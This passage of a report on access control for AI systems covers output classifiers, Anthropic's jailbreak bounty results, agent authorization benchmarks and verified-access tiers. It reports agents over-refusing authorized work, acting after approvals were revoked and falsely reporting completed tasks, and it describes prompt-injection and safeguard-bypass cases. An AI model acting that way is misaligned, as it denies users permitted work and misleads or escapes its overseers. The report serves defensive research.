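| Middle | 95% | 1% | 25 | 995 | 32% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 5 | 4,975 | 9% |

Moving from the middle to the strict threshold prevents 20 leaks a day but blocks almost 4,000 more good answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak does. Reviewers could check the blocked answers, but at two minutes each, the 1,470 blocks at the middle threshold would take 49 hours of work a day, and reviewers who find that most alarms are false may stop reading carefully.

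Setting the threshold by role can reduce the number of wrongly blocked answers. Suppose doctors, who may read most clinical information, receive 60,000 of the answers, of which only 20 are restricted. Other staff receive 40,000, of which 480 are restricted. With the lenient threshold for doctors and the middle one for everybody else, leaks rise from 25 a day to 28, while wrongly blocked answers fall from 995 to about 455, so about half of the blocks are now correct.

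Better controls earlier in the system reduce the share of blocks that are correct. If a retrieval filter cut the restricted answers from 500 a day to 5, the same classifier would still block about 1,000 good answers, and fewer than one block in 200 would be correct. But each correct block would be valuable because it would point to a fault in the filter or a mislabelled record.

### The same sentence from different sources

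An output check receives the text of an answer but not its source. Suppose the draft for the clerk contains the sentence "She had her gallbladder removed in March." The model may have taken this from the operation note, which the clerk isn't allowed to read, or from the clerk's own question, because the patient mentioned the operation on the phone. A check that relies on the text and the clerk's role must treat both cases the same way. Allowing the sentence leaks the note in the first case, and blocking it withholds something the clerk already knows in the second. A better classifier can't fix this, because the sentence is identical in both cases. Bhatt and colleagues make this criticism of data loss prevention (DLP) tools, which can't determine whether an answer derives from data the user isn't allowed to see.

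The limit matters less when a role excludes a whole subject. If clerks may not receive any diagnosis, the check only has to recognise diagnoses. But the ward doctor may read only the diagnoses of assigned patients, so the check would have to establish whose diagnosis the answer contains, and the answer may identify the person only as "the patient in bed four".

Comparing each answer with the text of files the user isn't allowed to read could miss a paraphrase, and the checking program would need access to every restricted file. For documents in the prompt, the intersection rule works better because it doesn't depend on the answer's wording.

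### Answers that appear word by word

Most assistants stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A check on the complete answer then comes too late, because the user has already read it. The application can wait for the whole answer, hold back a sentence or two at a time, or score the text after every token and stop when the score gets too high.

Sharma and colleagues chose the last option. After each token, their output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, it learns to predict the label of the whole answer from every possible beginning. Towards the end of training, the prediction at token t becomes the highest score so far:

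p(t) = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

This matches how the system works in use, because once it has stopped an answer, a lower score later on makes no difference.

Training on beginnings creates a difficulty. Two answers may start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them becomes harmful afterwards. Ordinary training pushes the score of the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's later version, reduce this problem in two ways. They average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. They also weight each position in the training loss by its averaged score z̄:

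w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / the sum of exp(z̄(s)) over all positions s

Positions that look harmless then count for very little, and a confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily.

Other researchers have tried to detect harmful content before the answer is finished. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a monitor on 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels on individual tokens. It reached performance of over 95%, comparable to checks on whole answers, after processing an average of 18% of the answer's tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) has software continue an unfinished answer in several ways and trains a classifier to predict how harmful the continuations are on average. This modestly raised the F1 score on streamed answers, from 80.4 for an existing classifier of the same size to 81.9.

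Early detection is much more useful against dangerous instructions than against a leaked diagnosis. Instructions for making a weapon take many paragraphs, so stopping after the first fifth withholds most of them. But a diagnosis can be a single word, and in a 100-word answer a clerk could read it well before the eighteenth word. The hospital should therefore hold back at least a sentence at a time, and it could hold back short answers until they are complete.

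The software around the classifier can fail too. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, an error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its output checks than any other developer covered here. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of permitted and forbidden questions and answers, other software translates and rewords them, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results.

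Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first prototype with ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many for a commercial product. With recalibrated thresholds and better training data, a later version refused about 1.74% under the same rules. A version covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's own training.

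Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the attacks on the prototype to measure how much each part contributed. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding a classifier on the question reduced this to 2%, and adding another on the answer reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the question classifier.

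Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against these classifiers. Government testers found others in early versions, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that one of them led the company to redesign the system. A common weakness was that the output classifier read the answer without the question, and an answer in disguised language can look harmless until one knows what was asked. Disguising answers also makes the model less accurate. Two such techniques cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. That loss of accuracy protects a company worried about complex weapons instructions, but it wouldn't protect a hospital much, because a model needs little skill to disguise one diagnosis.

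Cunningham and colleagues therefore let one classifier read the question and answer together, then looked for cheaper ways to do the same. In the final design, a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's own activations, screens every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of live traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

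Anthropic tested four designs with human attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of the target questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
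| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fourth design had the best record, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. But one vulnerability is a small number to judge by. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks in the third design after bounty hunters had found none, so the same could happen to the fourth.

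Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025, though it is about a third lower than the rate in the first row of the table. At 0.05%, the hospital would block about 50 answers a day instead of 995. But the hospital probably couldn't match that rate, because weapons questions stand out from ordinary traffic, while nearly every answer in a hospital concerns somebody's health. The 2025 classifiers also made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on other traffic. In addition, the table counts a vulnerability only when more than five questions are answered, so it wouldn't include a clerk who obtained a single diagnosis.

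In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific tasks. Automated attacks on mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These results cover all the model's safeguards together, including its training.

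Two later changes to Fable 5 show the difference between widening a block and improving a classifier. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. In biology, the company at first blocked almost everything, then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The new classifier still "generally" catches dangerous and dual-use research, but it may miss more than the old one did.

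### One rule for every user

Like ordinary safety training, these classifiers apply the same rule to everyone, so they can't enforce the hospital's table. Fable 5 blocked penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses. In a post on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that such work differs from a crime only in who does it and under what authorization. The classifier couldn't determine either, so the company expected to block the work for all users until it could limit access to "known good actors". For its newest models, Anthropic keeps strong safeguards on the public version and lets organisations apply for the other (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), an approach that a later section examines.

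Wybitul would tie such classifiers to users' credentials, but noted in 2025 that nobody had validated them for sorting answers into risk categories. Such sorting is harder than the task Anthropic tested, because a classifier with one rule only has to separate forbidden content from everything else. With a rule for each role, it also has to distinguish the forbidden categories from one another. If it mislabels a diagnosis as an invoice, the application will release the diagnosis to the clerk, because the lookup correctly shows that the clerk may read invoices.

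## How is access checked when the model works through tools?

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as "send email" with a recipient and an attachment. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes another call, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

Suppose the billing clerk asks the hospital's agent to deal with a letter from an insurer. The agent might open the letter, look up the patient's invoices and email the insurer. If it also attaches the operation note, it sends the diagnosis outside the hospital, but a check on its reply to the clerk would find nothing wrong because the reply is only "Done". A wrong tool call can also change records or spend money.

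Each call therefore raises two questions: may this user do this, and did a trusted source ask for it?

allow(call) = (the user may take this action on this resource) AND (whoever prompted the call may give the agent tasks)

The clerk may send invoices to insurers, so an email with an invoice attached passes the test of the user's permissions. But if a sentence hidden in the letter told the agent to send the invoice to some other address, the call should fail because of its source. (Whether the recipient may read the attachment is a matter for the confidentiality labels described earlier.)

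### What agent software tells the model

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, audited four open-source runtimes, the programs that connect a model to chat channels and tools. All four come from the OpenClaw family. The researchers traced the code that builds the prompt and recorded which facts about the sender reach the model:

- OpenClaw works out whether the sender is the owner, but uses this only to block certain tools.
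- NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and adds a list of chats that may reach the agent. It doesn't change the prompt.
- SecLawAI passes on a chat number and the sender's first name, which the sender can change at will.
- IronClaw keeps a stable identifier for each user, but drops it before the text goes to the model.

None of the four gives the model a list of what the user may do. Siu and colleagues also found no check that compares a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. Except for the owner-only tools, the model makes almost every authorization decision, and it lacks the information it needs to make them.

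OpenClaw's developers chose this deliberately. Their security policy covers only "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)". That is a reasonable answer to the question about the user, since a sole owner may do everything. It doesn't address the question about the source, because the owner's agent still reads emails and web pages from other people.

### One changed field, two correct answers

SudoBench, the benchmark from the same paper, tests how well models decide when they do have the facts. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The agent should carry out a request in one scenario of each pair and refuse it in the other. The two scenarios differ only in one field that the runtime supplies.

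In one pair of test cases, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items. The memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a senior manager. Its text is the same in both cases, but the header above it differs. In the first case, the header names the firm's head of strategy as the author and marks the author as verified, so the agent should send the list. In the second, the header names an outsider whose identity the runtime couldn't verify, so the agent should not send it. A model passes only if it gets both cases right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

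The pairs fall into three groups of 45. In one, which includes the memo, the document's author changes. In another, the user changes, and only one user has permission for the request. In the third, the request comes from a verified colleague's document in both halves of the pair, but the session's permissions cover it in only one. This group tests whether a model treats a trusted author as sufficient permission.

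Siu and colleagues ran ten models under four conditions and calculated the results for a fifth, in which an "oracle" blocks every call that the agent should not make:

| What the model receives | Both halves right | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization context | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| List of permissions | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
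| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Both, plus the oracle | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

Without context, the model can't distinguish the two halves, so the 5.8% reflects only random variation in its answers. Source labels score low on average because they help with only one group of pairs, raising the result there from 6.2% to 49.6%.

The models failed in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorized request but completed only a third of the authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best joint score, at 64.4%. The tests date from April and May 2026, and several of the models now have successors, so current scores may well be higher.

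False permissions written into a document also misled some models. Models followed such text in 25 of 300 runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants. Six models never followed it, but with 15 runs for each type of forgery, their results are consistent with a true rate of up to 18%.

### Why blocking cannot repair a refusal

The oracle raises the joint score only to 63% because it can act only on calls that the model makes. Software can stop the email if the model tries to send the contact list for an outsider, but it has no call to allow if the model declines to send the list for the head of strategy.

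The share of authorized requests that models completed barely changed between conditions, from 61% to 63%. To find out why, Siu and colleagues had a model classify 500 of the failures. In 22%, the agent refused because the material was sensitive, regardless of the permissions, with remarks such as "this is HR data". In another 12%, it wrongly claimed that an authorization was missing. The remaining failures were due to confusion about the task or other reasons, or were too unclear to classify.

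The test itself caused some of these failures. It stopped each run after five turns, and some file reads returned errors that a real system would not give. Leaving out runs that reached the limit raises completion with full context from 62.9% to 66.7%. The test also wrongly counted some runs as correct refusals when the agent had falsely reported doing what it was asked.

Nearly all of a hospital's data is sensitive, which might make results worse there. In a smaller test of 45 pairs set in a fictional hospital, agents acted on neither half in 35% to 42% of pairs, slightly more than the 34% to 37% in the consulting firm. At these rates, staff would often have to do authorized work themselves.

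The oracle is also easier to build for some requests than for others. Checking whether the clerk may open a file is a lookup, but checking whether an outsider's memo caused a particular email requires tracking where information came from as it passes through the model.

### Rules at the tool boundary

SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe, does this tracking with a graph. Whenever the agent calls a tool, receives a result or messages another agent, the software adds a link showing which way the information went. Tools, agents and document stores carry fixed labels:

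| Labelled item | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool, document store | Privacy | General, personal |
| Tool, agent, document store | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

Before each call, a decision engine compares the graph with a set of ABAC rules. The main rule against prompt injection amounts to this:

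deny B if information flowed from tool A to tool B, AND A is external and unfiltered, AND B writes or executes, AND B's sensitivity is moderate or high

If the hospital labels the email reader "external" and "unfiltered", an agent that has read the insurer's letter can no longer issue a refund in that task. The rule doesn't depend on recognising a malicious sentence. Another rule stops the agent from sending any email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. A third stops an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, either directly or by asking a trusted agent to use it (the confused deputy problem).

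On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks also used to test FIDES, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark, including a version in which the malicious text came from a document store. In that version, up to 80% of attacks succeeded without protection.

Ji and colleagues measured task completion on a different benchmark, API-Bank, after rewriting each conversation as a single request:

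| Tools needed | Unprotected agent: correct | SEAgent: correct | SEAgent: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

The restriction seems to reduce task success only slightly, but these tasks may rarely need an agent to read outside text and then take a sensitive action. FIDES enforced a similar restriction and could no longer complete many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. In a separate test with several agents, SEAgent's success rates were mostly as good as the baseline's, but the researchers had not switched on the policies, so that test didn't measure how enforcing them affects success.

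The two false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also reopen the path the rule was meant to close.

SEAgent's perfect record depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then checked. The system allows a call by default if no rule matches it. Its labels don't include the user's role, so the published rules treat the doctor and the clerk alike. The rules mostly check whether a trusted source requested the action. A hospital would still need its ordinary permission check on every call.

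### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted text out of planning. According to Ji and colleagues, one model sees only the user's request and writes the sequence of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads emails and documents but only extracts information from them, so a malicious email can't add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that the system also checks each call against the origin of its data. The same paper criticizes CaMeL for writing its plans in a subset of Python, because some features of that language make it hard to prove where information can go.

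An attacker may still be able to change the details of a planned step. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home scenario in which the owner asked the agent to let in their daughter, using the ID number in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent let the wrong person in.

A stricter rule could forbid any ID that comes from a message, but then the owner's legitimate request would fail too. The same trade-off would apply to SEAgent, depending on how its operator labelled the message tool. Fixing the plan in advance also works poorly for a task like "complete the action items in this memo", since the agent can't know the steps until it has read the memo. CaMeL is better suited to routine work with predictable steps, while SEAgent lets the agent plan as it goes, but some calls will fail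 partway through the task.

Newer designs check the source of each argument in a call. *ActGov* (2026) can accept an email address that the user typed and reject the same address if it came from an untrusted email. A model classifies where the argument came from and ordinary rules then decide, so a misclassification could still cause a wrong decision. In *ToolFence* (2026), an isolated model reads only the user's task and the tool descriptions, then sets limits before the agent sees any outside text. For example, it may require a sensitive argument to come from a named field in a named tool's result. This would help with the daughter's ID if it arrived in a fixed field, but not if it was in the free text of a message.

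*AGENTCAP* (2026) issues permissions for a single request and checks them at the tool boundary. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, and across the models tested, usefulness under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the unprotected agents. The paper leaves for future work attackers who adapt to the defence.

### When an approval no longer holds

A task can take minutes or hours, and permissions may change in that time. Suppose a doctor approves sending a discharge letter to another hospital. The agent reads the approval and prepares the email. The patient then objects and the doctor withdraws the approval, but the agent sends the letter anyway. Checking that the file is still the approved version wouldn't catch this, because the letter hasn't changed.

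*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products, 13 of them about OpenClaw. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For instance, one product ran a command with arguments it had not shown the user.

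The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, checks the approval at the moment when the action takes effect. The approval must still be live, and it must cover exactly this action. The facts behind it must be current, any earlier steps must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled this branch of the task. All of these conditions must hold for the same approval:

allow if there is an approval J such that J meets every condition

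A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose approval 3 was given for version 7 of a record, which has since changed to version 8. Approval 4 was for version 8, but its owner has revoked it. Software that checks the conditions separately would find one live approval and one that matches the current version, and would allow a change that neither approval permits.

To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and changed the approval, or a fact that it depended on, partway through. The prompt stated that the approval had to be valid. This table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority, out of 36 unless stated:

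| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests. The stronger models nearly always stopped when they received a notice. Most did much worse when they had to look up the status, because they often didn't look. The column without a signal is not an entirely fair test, since the models could not have detected some of the changes. But Sonnet 5.5 also went ahead after 9 of the 14 changes that it could have detected with its ordinary tools.

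LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved call without checking access again. In 23 test runs, it made 28 changes that were no longer authorized. Even an attentive model couldn't have stopped them, because it had no turn in which to intervene. With the added check, the software refused all 28. The check took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler program enforcing the same policy.

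The check is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the record. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the record's service uses it up as it makes the change. Like the short-lived tokens in a token exchange, a reservation can stay valid after a revocation until it expires. In the cloud tests, a reservation lifetime of 300 milliseconds was long enough for over 99% of changes to separate records.

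### When the user changes part of an instruction

Users also amend their instructions, and cancelling every approval after each amendment would be safe but tiresome. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, try to cancel only what the change affects. Their graph contains the user's permissions, facts from reliable sources, and values calculated from both. A link means that one item depends on another. If Δ is the set of items that change directly, the software must recheck:

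affected items = Δ ∪ everything that depends on Δ

For example, suppose an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, with a $100 limit on B's fare. An $80 flight for B is authorized. The user then moves B's trip to Saturday, when the fare is $120. The software cancels B's old flight choice and asks the user whether to raise B's limit by $20. It doesn't ask about A again, because A's booking doesn't depend on B's date. If the change broke one of the airline's rules, the software would block it without asking, because the user isn't authorized to waive that rule.

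Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The number of runs with at least one unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. The share of airline tasks completed without an unsafe change rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. On retail tasks, two models improved by 4 and 10 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 86.8% to 85.1%.

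They also built a test in which permissions or facts changed before a recorded action, and the user would answer at most four requests for approval. The graph method completed 91.7% of cases safely. A version that asked for every missing item completed 69.4% safely, because it used up its four requests on questions that other answers would have settled.

The method relies on developers to specify what depends on what. If a hospital's developer forgot to link an approved discharge letter to the patient's consent, the approval would remain in place after the patient withdrew consent.

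## How do AI companies give sensitive capabilities only to verified users?

The hospital can decide who reads a diagnosis because it employs its users and keeps a roster of them. A company that sells a model to the public has no such roster and may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. The information it worries about also differs from a diagnosis, because it is general knowledge that the model learned in training rather than a private record.

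Much of this information is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful work. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but it could also help someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Both may type the same words, so a safeguard based only on the wording must either obstruct the researcher or help the attacker. Cybersecurity has the same problem, which is why Fable 5's classifiers blocked penetration testing for all users.

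A model that guesses a user's purpose from the conversation relies on what the user writes, and an attacker can easily claim to be a vaccine researcher.

### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul's 2025 proposal replaces the guess with a check made outside the conversation:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk.
2. For each category, the company chooses a verification that users must complete.
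3. Whenever the model writes an answer, software works out whether the answer belongs to one of the categories.
4. If the user lacks the verification for that category, the system applies the graduated responses described earlier, from extra logging to refusal, with tighter restrictions for repeat offenders.

His example for the biology of pathogens has three levels:

| Risk | Example | Verification |
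|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

This is attribute-based access control (ABAC), with a verified attribute of the user and a category that software infers from the answer.

Existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for this purpose. Experts would have to break each topic into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often people use each piece for harmless and for harmful work. Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. He concedes that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

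The identity check would cost less than $2 per user with existing services. It doesn't show that somebody has good intentions, but it gives investigators a name and may deter some people.

Wybitul distinguishes two uses of the framework. In one, a company could ask for verification only for requests it currently refuses from everyone. Legitimate users can only gain from this, because they can still accept the refusal or verify themselves and get the answer. The effect on safety is less certain, because a dishonest user who passes verification gets an answer that nobody got before. Wybitul replies that the company can make verification strict enough to deter nearly all such users.

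The company could also require verification for questions that the model now answers freely. The main reason to do so is that attackers can split their requests into such questions, but it would inconvenience legitimate users.

### Requests split into innocent parts

Someone who expects a refusal can ask a series of ordinary questions and combine the answers. Each exchange looks harmless, so a check on one exchange at a time won't block any of them. The billing clerk who inferred a diagnosis from appointments and invoices unintentionally exploited the same weakness.

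Under Wybitul's framework, the model refuses these borderline questions by default, so the attacker needs a credential instead of clever wording. This should make the attack harder, but the refusals cover only the parts that fall into a restricted category. A verified user could still collect all the parts. To detect this, the company would have to examine a user's requests together, so either it or the customer would have to store them.

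To estimate the burden on users, Wybitul considered a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens. Using a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, already grouped by topic, he added up the topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "infect", excluding those that also contained fragments such as "agric". They made up 0.85% of the conversations. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

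Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper limit, but the method can overestimate or underestimate. The fragments include "neuro", which matches topics unrelated to pathogens, but not "vaccine" or "pandemic". The data also excludes businesses that reach the model through their own software, as a drug company might. The figure is also an average over all users. Most people would never notice the check, but a virologist might meet it in nearly every conversation until verified, so the figure supports gating pathogen questions only if virologists can get verified quickly.

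Nobody had tested the framework as a whole, or the risk-sorting classifiers and gated expert modules it might use. Wybitul didn't measure how many attackers a given check would deter, or how many researchers would give up on it. He suggested that companies find out through partial rollouts.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

AI companies have since built something similar for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. For six months the company made exceptions through two schemes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos, its model family most capable at hacking, to organisations that secure critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the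 two into one programme with three access tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
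| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days (target) | Two weeks (target), currently longer | No target |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

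To get Red Team Access, a hospital with its own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) would have to prove that it runs a serious security programme. It would name the team's leader and size, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. If the hospital uses outside testers, the testing firm applies instead. An established firm needs one recognised credential, such as full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams. A smaller firm can combine weaker evidence, including a year-old business registration and two certified testers.

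Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, so most hospitals and power companies would belong in the Defense tier.

Every tier still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with "stated malicious intent".

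### The programme as roles and attributes

Put as a single rule, a user gets reduced safeguards when five conditions hold:

permit = (the organisation holds the tier) AND (the user is in an assigned role or workspace) AND (login and key settings meet the tier's rules) AND (the tier covers the request) AND (the request is not barred in every tier)

The first two conditions are role-based access control (RBAC). Anthropic decides which organisations hold a tier, and each organisation's administrator decides which employees may use it. On Enterprise plans, the administrator attaches the tier to a custom role. API customers attach it to a workspace, which has its own members. The smaller Team plan gives everyone in the organisation access, which is a poor fit for the principle of least privilege.

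The caps of 75 and 25 limit how many members a role can have, like the rule that a department has one chairman. On the API, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. An organisation with 26 administrators couldn't use the top tier on the API.

The third condition adds attributes of the session. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The upper tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. The application form for these tiers calls for keys to be replaced at least every seven days, but the setup instructions require API keys to be turned off. Software can enforce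 the key settings, and a workspace stays inactive until it complies, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for background checks.

The last two conditions depend on classifying the request, which sometimes produces errors. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows.

A penetration test is legal only if the target's owner has agreed to it, and the rule doesn't cover this. An in-house red team promises to have the owner's consent when it applies for access, but when a request arrives, Anthropic probably can't tell whether a server belongs to the hospital or to somebody else. Verification establishes who the tester is, and the company depends on contracts and monitoring for the rest.

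### One model under two names

A company can use the same underlying model for its public and restricted tiers. In its announcement of version 5.2, Anthropic describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model, with Fable as the strongly safeguarded public version and Mythos as the version for approved organisations.

Anthropic therefore has to train only one model, and it can move a customer from one version to the other without retraining. But Fable's weights contain all of Mythos's capabilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use abilities meant for approved users. Bypassing the safeguards on a model with its cybersecurity module switched off would expose much less.

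Each tier also covers only one subject. The Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a verified penetration tester who asks about biological viruses gets no more help than before.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI's programme began with similar levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access changes the response to the same request. When asked to demonstrate a published vulnerability, the ordinary model refused and offered ways to detect the flaw instead. The model with trusted access wrote the demonstration but refused the next request, which was to try it on a live system. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out that request.

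In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the external safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each setup completed requests in an internal test of advanced, mostly offensive tasks:

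| Setup | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes an external filter, but it made almost no difference on this test because the model had also learned to refuse such requests itself. The test provides little evidence about routine defensive work, which is what Blue is for. The 95% result also means that the model refuses very few of these requests from users with Red access, so nearly all the protection at that level comes from deciding whom to admit and watching what they do.

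The tiers have since become more complicated. According to OpenAI, by the end of November Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol required Red. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, needs separate approval on top of Red. For GPT-6 Astra, a user with Blue gets reduced refusals only if their organisation holds Red, so the decision depends on attributes of both the user and the employer.

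At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, an administrator assigns access through roles or, on the API, through projects. OpenAI adds a switch that is off by default. In its coding app, Codex, an approved user has to turn on Daybreak before a request gets reduced safeguards. This works like activating a role for a single session in RBAC.

### Trusted access for biology

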